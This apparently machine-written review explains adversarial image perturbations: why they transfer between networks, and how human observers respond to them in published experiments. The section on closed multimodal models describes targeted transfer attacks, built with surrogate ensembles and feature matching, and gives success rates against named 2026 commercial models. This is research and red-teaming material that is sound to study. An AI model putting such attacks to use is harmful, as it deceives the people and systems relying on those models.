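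Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight rotation or shift, because they depend on how exact pixel values line up with the network's filters. When the attacker averages over many positions, a pattern that works in only one gains little. This averaging also resembles attacking an ensemble, because rotating the picture before the network classifies it creates a slightly different classifier. These classifiers all share one set of parameters, so they are likely to share more weaknesses than separately trained networks do.

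Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 targeted examples for Inception-v3 and tested each one on the network under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shift, brightness change and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and the network labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Both tests used the network that was attacked, so they show transfer between views but not between models. Making an example robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

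Recent transfer attacks use similar variation when searching for a perturbation. Jia and colleagues scale the picture's pixel values by factors from a quarter to four and shift its colour balance, then average the gradients across these versions so that the perturbation depends less on how one surrogate responds to particular lighting.

### Explaining transfer

According to Liu and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed early on that a perturbation transfers because it lines up closely with a model's weights. If so, two networks with similar weights should have gradients that point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were nearly at right angles to each other, which counts against this explanation for large networks. A weak connection is still possible. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 values typically have a cosine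 of about 0.003, so gradients with a cosine of 0.05 would be aligned well above chance and still be almost at right angles.

The decision boundaries matched much better. In the slice described above, which ran through a photograph of an anemone fish, the edges of the correctly labelled region nearly coincided across all five networks. A perturbation large enough to push the image out of that region in one network was therefore likely to do so in the others. Farther out, the networks differed in which category came next. This pattern is consistent with untargeted attacks transferring more readily than targeted ones, although slices through one photograph illustrate that explanation more than they prove it. It also doesn't explain why separately trained networks should have similar boundaries.

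Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks pick up the same fragile patterns from their training photographs. They define a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image. With two categories coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation in the budget:

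E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps to predict labels in ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can make it evidence against the correct label. Standard training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people could use it, so two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features. A perturbation that changes those features in this way in one network will also affect the other.

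In their main test, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 pictures until a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, nearly the whole collection looked mislabelled. New networks trained on it scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures when the wrong labels had been random, and 43.7% when each category always received the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10%. The networks must have learned something useful from the perturbations. The lower score is the stronger evidence for this, because in that version the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

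Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer by training five types of network on the relabelled pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those pictures. Five types are too few to establish a precise relationship. Preetum Nakkiran further supported the link by building adversarial examples specifically not to transfer. Networks trained on those could not learn to classify ordinary pictures well. His examples also show that non-robust features can't be the cause of every adversarial example, which Ilyas and colleagues accept.

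Features that people can't use are unlikely to be the whole cause of transfer either. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features, so if transfer depended on them alone, adversarially trained networks should make poor surrogates. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found instead that examples made on such networks transferred better than those made on ordinary ones, although the advantage shrank when the training used larger perturbations. Menn and colleagues found that averaging perturbations over many networks brought out shapes that people could recognise, such as the outline of a shark. On its own, the part of the perturbation on the object lowered the test networks' accuracy to 32–37%, compared with 61–69% for the part on the background. Some of what transfers may therefore be information that people use too.

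These accounts lead to different predictions about people. If transfer depends on similar category boundaries, perturbations should cause errors in people to the extent that human boundaries follow those of networks, but should seldom produce the answer the attacker chose. If it depends on features that people don't use, a perturbation made with a network should affect people no more than other noise of similar strength and texture. If it depends partly on features that people also use, the perturbation should push their answers towards the attacker's chosen category, and more strongly when it comes from a large ensemble or an adversarially trained network. The small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured in people fits the last prediction best.

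### Closed multimodal models in 2026

Multimodal models describe pictures in free text, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to aim at. The attacker instead picks a target photograph, say of a clock, and alters the elephant picture until the surrogates' internal representations of the two pictures are similar. Jia and colleagues match both a summary of the whole picture and groups of smaller patches. Their five surrogates are three versions of CLIP, the image-only network DINOv2 and the small open multimodal model InternVL3-1B.

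In August 2026 they tried 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five commercial models, at a budget of 16/255. Each model had to describe the altered picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o compared that description with the same model's description of the target photograph and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table also shows two earlier attacks, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, the latter from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026).

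| Target model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Targeted transfer to closed systems is no longer rare, but these results come from the researchers' own tests of their attack. They chose several of its settings by comparing success rates on six earlier commercial models, so the 75.0% average for those six is probably a little high. They did not use the five models in the table for this tuning, and the average success rate on those was 66.7%.

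Success rates also depend heavily on the threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a similarity threshold of 0.9. Its best attack succeeded on 3.3% of pairs with GPT-5.2, 3.8% with GPT-5.4 and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. Both papers include results for an older attack, M-Attack, which allows a rough comparison. Against GPT-5.4, M-Attack succeeded 21.9% of the time at the 0.5 threshold and 0.3% at 0.9, although its average similarity was nearly the same in the two papers, at about 0.26. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the model named the main subject of the target photograph. A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict, because two fair descriptions of the same photograph could score below it.

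*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% without querying the target, on a group of models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper uses a lenient threshold, counting a similarity of 0.3 as success, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

In these studies, newer models did not consistently resist attacks better than older ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% success on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Jia and colleagues' success rates fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which asked models whether an altered picture matched an altered caption, found small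 GPT-5 models more resistant than small GPT-4.1 models.

### Where transfer fails

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reported that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the surrogate, the target and the data. The range is still wide. In Jia and colleagues' tests on the six earlier commercial models, two older targeted attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

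Making a model give a specific wrong answer remains much harder than causing any error. In one set of tests in the MPCAttack paper, targeted attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time and untargeted ones 64.0%.

Differences between the surrogate and the target also affect transfer. In *On Success and Simplicity*, an attack called SGA, built on a single surrogate, succeeded on 91.1% of pairs with one open model, LLaVA-Mistral-7B, and on 66.6% with another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a possible reason. When they compared ten image encoders on the same photograph, the encoders gave weight to quite different regions. An attack that concentrates its changes where the surrogate is sensitive may therefore put much of its perturbation in parts that barely affect the target. Their method covers parts of the picture, records how an open multimodal model's description changes, and puts more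 of the perturbation where the description changes most. Running this test on the target itself raised the best success rate only from 93% to 97%, so the open model was a good substitute for the closed ones.

Simple image processing can weaken an attack before the picture reaches the model. Jia and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs with the six earlier commercial models, where their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time undefended. JPEG compression reduced that to 80.3%. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%, which suggests that the attack relies partly on very fine detail. Human vision also loses fine detail, especially away from the centre of gaze. Elsayed and colleagues therefore placed a layer that imitates the eye's blurring in front of each of the ten networks in their ensemble, so that their perturbations could not depend on detail the eye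 would lose.

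## Whether people can recognise what the machine saw

If people and networks respond to some of the same features, a person might be able to look at an adversarial image and guess what the network called it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 crowd workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In seven, they told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to "think like a machine" and guess its answer.

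Four experiments used the same 48 "fooling images". Anh Nguyen and colleagues had evolved these patterns on a computer until AlexNet labelled each one as a familiar object. They had called such images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". A fooling image is not made from an original photograph, so it has no correct label and no perturbation budget. For example, AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Some participants chose between "bagel" and a label taken at random from another image, while others chose between "bagel" and AlexNet's second choice, "pretzel". Two further groups saw all 48 labels at once, and one of these groups answered the question "What is this?" without being told about a machine.

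The remaining experiments used other kinds of image. Participants matched eight squares of coloured static to object names, with sample photographs of each object to help. They guessed how a network had misclassified 100 altered handwritten digits. They also chose between the network's label and a random one for 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and for 106 computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces, made the same way as Athalye and colleagues' turtle.

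In every experiment, at least 81% of participants agreed with the network more often than they would have by guessing. Agreement was above chance on at least 71% of the images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition predicts machine errors better than researchers had imagined.

### How often people agreed

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data and objected that the percentage of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often those people agreed with the network.

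With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. The probability of k matches by guessing is

C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ,

which gives about 37% for one match and 26% for two or more. A group of blindfolded participants would therefore score about 45% on this measure. The real groups scored 88% and 90%, but not one of their 335 members matched AlexNet on half of the images.

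The table puts Zhou and Firestone's percentages beside the mean agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
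| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement with the network varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. When Dujmović and colleagues asked people "What is this?", a majority chose AlexNet's label for only one image, which plainly looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was not reliably above chance.

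The digits provide the weakest evidence. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, found that "8" dominated people's answers, whichever digit the network had chosen. Someone who always answers "8" will agree with the network whenever it mistakes an image for an 8, even if they noticed nothing about the picture.

The journal eLife published the paper by Dujmović and colleagues with its peer reviews. One reviewer writes as an author of the 2019 study, and Firestone is the only reviewer named. Responding to an earlier draft of the paper, this reviewer says the 2019 study claimed only that the images are not "totally unrecognizable". The reviewer compares this to saying that a diet is not totally ineffective if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most of them lose very little.

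The reviewer is right on that narrow claim, since all eight means in the table are above chance. The published version of the critique also accepts that counting participants is a reasonable way to test for above-chance agreement. But the count doesn't measure how strong the agreement is, and in the 48-label experiments people disagreed with AlexNet about nine times out of ten.

### How the wrong options change the result

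One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labelled it a volcano. If the options are "volcano", "penguin", "computer keyboard" and "chain-link fence", a person can pick "volcano" even if the image looks very little like one, because only a volcano is likely to be glowing and orange. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which fit an orange glow.

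They did the same for ten of the 48 images, with 100 people seeing these competing options and another 100 seeing random ones. Mean agreement was 49.8% with random options and 28.5% with competing ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who ruled out two wrong options each time and guessed between the other two would average 50%, about the same as the group with random options.

The reviewer called this almost a form of "double-dipping", because the researchers had picked the labels that seemed to them to fit best, then found that other people agreed. Zhou and Firestone had never claimed that people would prefer the network's label to all 999 others. The reviewer's point is a fair objection to treating 28.5% as the true level of agreement, but the drop still shows that much of the original agreement came from people ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit.

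AlexNet was more than 99% confident in "volcano" with all 1,000 labels available, while a person's guess seems far more hesitant. Part of this difference comes from softmax, the calculation that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. If one label's raw score is 6 points higher than another's, its probability is about 400 times as high. Zhou and Firestone suggest that treating people's answers as votes and applying a similar calculation could make a crowd look just as confident. However, when people guessed the machine's answer from 48 labels, AlexNet's label was their most common choice for only 12 of the 48 images. For the other 36, the calculation would make the crowd look confident in a different label.

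The choice of images matters as much as the choice of options. Nguyen and colleagues made five fooling images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. They then tested 200 participants on the two sets, with wrong options chosen at random. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although networks were equally confident about both sets.

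Other types of image produced little or no agreement. With ten options, people matched the network on about 26% of fooling images made for ImageNet networks, but on close to 10%, the chance level, of those made for networks that recognise digits. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own coloured static with a gradient attack and asked 200 people which of three squares contained a given object. Their answers were at chance overall, and no single image scored reliably above chance.

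The reviewer accepted this last result but suggested that the eye's loss of fine detail could explain it. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't explain why a single method produced both readable and unreadable fooling images. They add that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes in ways anyone can see. These points count against eyesight as a general explanation, but they don't rule it out for the static.

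Their final experiment is the most relevant to transfer. They selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. If images that transfer well between networks also transferred to people, participants should have agreed with the networks often. Agreement was above chance when the wrong options were random, but slightly below chance when they were competing labels. This time the researchers based the competing labels on suggestions from 20 other people, which partly answers the charge of double-dipping. Participants agreed with each other more often than with the networks.

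Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture holds that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target category if the attack's noise is visible, its images transfer well, and the attacked model recognises objects about as accurately as people do. The result with random options fits this conjecture, but the result with competing options suggests the resemblance is often too vague to single out one category.

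### Shapes hidden in perturbations

Unlike fooling images, which are complete pictures, an attack on the elephant photograph adds a perturbation to something people already recognise. Menn and colleagues looked for recognisable shapes in averages of such perturbations, each taken over 2,700 perturbations from 270 networks. If the random parts of these perturbations were independent, averaging would shrink them about 52-fold (√2,700). Perturbations from the same network are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

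Participants saw the averaged perturbations without the photographs and chose one of 20 categories for each. The perturbations were rescaled to make them easier to see. Twelve people judged each of four sets, which together contained 200 perturbations. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores in each set, mean accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

People were not tested in the same way on perturbations from a single network. VGG-16 was, and it identified 5.5% of the perturbations made on ResNet-50 alone and 56.0% of the averaged ones. This suggests that averaging made the shapes recognisable. Averaging perturbations from the Square Attack, which does not use gradients, produced similar shapes, so they are not just a by-product of using gradients.

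For the 80.7% figure, the "correct" answer was the category of the original photograph. In an untargeted attack, the perturbation tends to resemble a faint negative of the object, so adding it to a picture of an elephant lowers the contrast of the features that identify the elephant. Someone who looks at the perturbation and answers "elephant" has recognised the object that the perturbation was meant to hide. The result therefore doesn't show that the perturbation would make anyone see something else.

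Targeted attacks can add features of the chosen category. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations that turned a Siamese cat into a tiger, the fur became more orange and the stripes stronger. A hen changed into a cock gained a larger, redder crest. These changes were subtler, and Menn and colleagues did not measure how well people recognised them. They chose similar categories on purpose, because networks can turn a car into a snake in many different ways, and those differences tend to cancel out when averaged.

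### Guessing an error and making one

People can work out what label a machine gave an image without misperceiving the image themselves. One of Zhou and Firestone's photographs shows a subway train with a small patch of noise in the corner, and a network labelled the photograph a milk can. The researchers who designed that attack had noticed that such patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the target object. A participant who spots a tiny milk can in the patch will choose "milk can" while still seeing a train.

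The participant also had no way to answer "train". In the experiments with altered digits, noisy corners and rendered objects, the answer options did not include what the picture really showed. Even if a perturbation had changed what people saw, their answers in these experiments would have looked the same as good guesses.

The "What is this?" version removed the instruction to think like a machine, and agreement barely changed. Zhou and Firestone take this as a sign that people and networks agree more generally. The blog post points out that participants in both versions may have been choosing whichever label the image most resembled, which would produce the same result.

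Zhou and Firestone accept much of this distinction. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog, and they doubt that participants recognised most of the images. They argue that a network's output can't show this difference because the network must always give a label. Firestone argues more generally in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should match the constraints on people and machines before concluding that they see differently. This is a good reason to give people a limited set of labels, but choosing one of those labels doesn't mean that a person misperceived the image.

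*Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone's study of adversarial speech, argues that people can't explicitly report much of what they perceive. A perturbation may therefore affect people even if they can't identify the network's label.

Evidence that an observer was misled needs a different kind of test:

- People label the clean photograph correctly, so there is a right answer to lose.
- The question is what the picture shows, and the options include the true category.
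- The altered picture changes people's answers more than an equally strong perturbation that was not designed to produce the chosen label. Otherwise the cause could simply be that noise makes pictures harder to see.
- For a targeted attack, answers move towards the chosen category. A general rise in errors is not enough.
- The researchers fix the images and options in advance and report average results for all of them.

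The blog post sets a stricter standard, requiring people to make the same errors as the network at the same rate. That would suit a claim that people and networks process images alike, but a small, reliable shift in people's answers is enough to show that a perturbation can mislead them at all. Forced-choice tests of small perturbations on ordinary photographs can detect such a shift, although a changed answer is an error only if the picture still shows what it did before.

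## Small perturbations from ordinary networks tested on people

Most of the evidence on whether an adversarial perturbation can sway a person comes from two studies that used ordinary networks, meaning ones without adversarial training. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues flashed heavily altered photographs at people in a laboratory. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues let online participants look at photographs with much smaller alterations for as long as they liked. The studies are not independent, because the 2018 paper's seven authors all worked on the 2023 paper, and the first experiment in the 2023 paper presents the 2018 data again.

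### Brief glimpses of large perturbations

With unlimited time, people name almost any clear photograph correctly, so a weak perturbation would cause few errors. Elsayed and colleagues made the task harder by showing each photograph only briefly. Their 38 participants each sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross in the middle, where a photograph about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each to cut short the visual processing that continues after a picture disappears. The short exposure was also meant to leave the brain little time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, because the networks under attack pass information in only one direction, from the pixels to the label.

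Participants pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers computed the perturbations on an ensemble of ten networks, with an L∞ limit of 32 levels out of 255, to make the networks classify each image as the other category in its pair. They left out pet photographs with large green lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs, so participants could have answered from the colour alone.

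To control for the effect of noise alone, the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same L∞ and L2 norms and much the same texture, but its light and dark patches no longer line up with the parts of the animal they were computed for. On two networks outside the ensemble, upright perturbations succeeded at least 57% of the time, while flipped ones changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. If people also made more errors with upright perturbations, the strength of the noise could not be the reason.

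People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues later estimated the increase in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Elsayed and colleagues also report in their preprint that a participant was less accurate with the upright version in 61 of 91 cases. There are 91 cases because most of the 38 people took part in more than one of the three comparisons. The statistical test appears to treat the cases as separate people, so the interval may be somewhat too narrow.

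The experiment also had a condition in which neither answer was right. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might briefly see an aeroplane, altered so that networks would label it a dog. The perturbation could then influence only which wrong answer the person gave. If it merely degraded the image, people should have chosen "dog" half the time. In all three groups, they chose the target category reliably more often than that. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. The bias was reliable among quick answers but not among slow ones.

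This condition is good evidence that the perturbations carry information about the chosen category that people can detect. It doesn't show that anyone mistook an aeroplane for a dog, because people couldn't choose "aeroplane". In the comparison with flipped perturbations, they could choose the true category, so it comes closer to testing for a real mistake. One of the four people who glimpsed the clean version of a spider photograph called it a snake, compared with four of the six who glimpsed the altered version. This shows what such a mistake might look like, but with so few people it is only an illustration.

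### What the flipped control leaves open

Veerabadran and colleagues raised three concerns about this first experiment. The forced choice between two categories could not show whether people saw a dog, some third thing, or a poor picture of a cat. The perturbations were also larger than is usually necessary to fool a network. Finally, the flipped control is as strong as the original perturbation but covers different parts of the image. For example, the upright perturbation might blur the ears and whiskers that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one blurs the carpet.

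The size of the perturbations makes this objection more serious. For a picture 256 pixels wide and high, an L∞ budget of 32 levels allows an L2 change of up to about 56 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) estimates that people can still recognize objects after random L2 changes of up to about 30. The 2018 perturbations might therefore be large enough to disrupt recognition for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

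To see whether the effect depended on the short exposure, Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog comparison online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. This fits the explanation that the perturbations obscure parts of the image, such as an ear, since looking longer wouldn't reveal them. The researchers accept that obscuring may account for some of the original effect. But a perturbation that made a cat look slightly more like a dog would also keep working without a time limit, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

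Elsayed and colleagues (2018) wrote that their images did not fool people who had unlimited time, but they based this mostly on looking at the pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, likewise describe images from ordinary networks as fooling people only when time is short. The untimed result supports this for most of the pictures, since people still got more than 86% of the altered ones right. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because the gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range found with brief exposure.

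Obscuring is a poor explanation for the results in the condition where both answer choices were wrong, because hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to answer "dog" instead of "cat". But that condition allowed even larger perturbations, of up to 40 levels. Perturbations that strong can add visible texture, which people forced to guess may use as a clue.

### Pairs of pictures without a time limit

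The next three experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and longer exposures. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose one. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. For comparison, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey on spotting perturbations. The survey's instructions used 8 levels as the example of a highly perturbed picture and 1 level as an example that might be difficult to spot.

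Showing people a pair of pictures solves the main problem with asking them to name a single one. If a single photograph shows an omelette, the omelette dominates what people see, and a faint trace of a cat won't change their answer. When both pictures show the same omelette, the perturbations are the only difference between them that can guide the choice.

The researchers split each experiment's roughly 390 participants into four groups by category or pair of categories. Each session had 104 questions, eight of which were catch trials with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside a cat. If a participant failed one catch trial, or two in Experiment 4, the program ended the session and the researchers discarded that person's answers. The researchers computed the perturbations on six networks. They made the perturbations robust to rotation, resizing and shifts because people at home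 sit at different distances from different screens.

**Experiment 2** used photographs that already showed the category in question. One version of a cat photograph had a perturbation that raised the networks' score for "cat", and the other had one that lowered it. Both versions show a cat, so people are asked a sensible question. But the perturbation that raises the score might sharpen the cat, and the one that lowers it might blur the cat. If so, someone who always picked the clearer picture would agree with the networks without noticing anything specific to cats.

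In **Experiment 3**, one picture in each pair was a photograph of something other than a cat, altered towards "cat". The other had the same perturbation mirrored from left to right, so the two perturbations were equally strong and had matching statistics. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. A mirrored perturbation can still be less noticeable than the original, depending on the image beneath it, so a participant who saw no cat in either picture might have chosen the unmirrored version because it looked more distorted. In a separate test, the unmirrored versions did look more distorted, but perceived distortion did not explain people's choices in Experiment 3.

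**Experiment 4** has the best control of the three. Both pictures had perturbations towards new categories, for example one towards "elephant" and the other towards "clock". In alternating blocks of trials, participants chose which picture looked more like an elephant or which looked more like a clock. They could average above 50% only if their choices changed with the question. If the elephant version were more distorted, a participant who always picked the more distorted picture would agree with the networks on every elephant question and disagree on every clock question, averaging 50%. The same is true of any preference for sharper, brighter or stranger pictures.

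The weakness of Experiment 4 is its question, which makes little sense. When asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, one person may go by a general impression, while another may search for anything resembling fur. The researchers told participants to use their own perceptual judgment, but also that their answers would be compared with a machine's, so some may have looked for clues, especially at 16 levels, where the alterations are easier to see.

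| Experiment | The two pictures | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval) | Correlation with a network outside the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More cat-like and less cat-like versions of a cat | 389 | 53–55% | 0.13 |
| 3 | An image altered towards a new category, and the same with its perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% | 0.29 |
| 4 | An image altered towards one new category, and the same image altered towards another | 389 | 55–57% | 0.18 |

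The percentages average over all four budgets. In each experiment the bias grew with the budget and was above chance in all four groups, although it was stronger for some categories than others. Even at a budget of 2 levels, it was small but statistically reliable. The last column compares people with a network that was not used to make the images. Pairs that produced a stronger preference in that network tended to produce a stronger one in people, but the relationship was weak, so a network's response is a poor predictor of which pictures will bias people.

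Veerabadran and colleagues also checked for simpler explanations. They found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the result in Experiment 4, or that people responded mainly to the most noticeable perturbations. The bias disappeared when they shuffled the data, as expected if it reflected a real link between the perturbations and the answers.

### What a two-point shift means

In Experiment 4, with perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images favoured the predicted picture in 85.3% of the same choices.

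A simple model makes the gap easier to judge. Suppose the perturbation decides the choice on some fraction s of trials and the observer tosses a coin on the rest. The proportion of predicted choices is then

p = s + (1 − s)/2 = ½ + s/2.

For people, p = 0.52 gives s = 0.04, so the perturbation would decide one choice in 25. For the network, p = 0.853 gives s ≈ 0.71, or about seven choices in ten. The model need not be true, because a very slight effect on every trial, mostly masked by the observer's own variability, would also produce 52%. Either way, a person who answered 24 such questions would make an average of 12.5 predicted choices, instead of the 12 expected by chance.

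The participants were probably unaware of the effect. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), two of the researchers report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This doesn't count against the result, because people can use visual signals too weak for them to notice, but it does mean the effect is visible only in the average of many answers.

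Someone who picks the left-hand omelette as more elephant-like would still call it an omelette if asked what it was. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this by showing people single altered pictures and asking them to classify each one. Even at 16 levels, people made relatively few errors. A result of 52% therefore doesn't mean that a small share of people saw an elephant in the omelette.

By the standards in the previous section, the paired experiments show influence but not error. People's answers moved towards the attacker's category, and Experiment 4 included a control that rules out simple visual preferences as the explanation. But when people are asked which of two omelettes looks more like an elephant, neither answer is wrong. The 2018 experiment did have a correct answer, but it took much larger perturbations to make people answer incorrectly. Neither study shows that small perturbations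 from ordinary networks make people misname an object.

Inattention explains very little of the difference between people and networks. If participants had answered one trial in ten at random, their rate on the other nine would have been only 52.2%. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four deeper causes:

- People learn from a far richer visual world than collections of photographs provide.
- People use vision for many purposes besides naming things.
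- Human vision represents depth and separate objects, which most image classifiers do at best implicitly.
- The brain has feedback connections, which common image networks lack.

Studies on networks have linked each of these to greater robustness, but the experiments on people did not test any of them.

Recordings from monkeys suggest that part of the difference already exists in individual cells. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured responses in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object recognition system. For perturbations of the same size, units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the recording sites. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers could use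 the network's own gradients to find damaging perturbations but had to rely on an imperfect model of the recording sites for the monkeys.

### Which networks, and whether to imitate the eye

If people and networks share some sensitivity to perturbations, the type of network might affect how strongly its perturbations sway people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network. A convolutional network, loosely inspired by the visual system, passes small filters over the picture and combines their outputs in later layers. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the start. Both models were trained on the same photographs and had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

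In a version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from the convolutional model and 52.5% when they came from the self-attention model. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Perturbations can therefore affect people even when they come from a network whose layout doesn't resemble the visual system's. These effects were smaller than the average in the main Experiment 4, which used six networks, while each model here combined only two. This fits the general finding that perturbations made on larger ensembles transfer better, but the two experiments' networks were also trained differently, so ensemble size may not be the cause.

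Experiment 5 compared the two designs directly, using pairs of pictures perturbed towards the same category, one with each model, at a budget of 16 levels. The 396 participants chose the self-attention version as more like the category about 60 to 63% of the time. The researchers connect this preference with shape, which people are known to rely on heavily. On test pictures whose outline suggests one category and texture another, the self-attention model classified by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional model 41.7%.

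This is by far the largest shift in the online experiments, but its control is weaker than Experiment 4's. Both pictures were perturbed toward the same category, so the question can't be reversed. Anyone who prefers pictures with more visible structure will favour the self-attention version whether the question is about cats or bottles. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with the difference in edges (0.16). The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast that could explain the preference. They interpret the edges as shape information that people and self-attention networks share, which is plausible, but a general liking for crisp edges would produce the same result.

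In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the layer imitating the eye's blurring was important for transfer to people. They had informally examined one photograph of a cat that already resembled a dog, and it became less dog-like when they removed the layer. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the layer in Experiments 2 to 4 but report that it was not essential, and they could not detect a reliably strong increase in bias from adding it. From the same photograph, Elsayed and colleagues also suspected that using many networks mattered and that a budget of 8 levels might be enough. The later experiments supported the suspicion about the budget, since even 2 levels produced a bias.

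### Later tests and criticism

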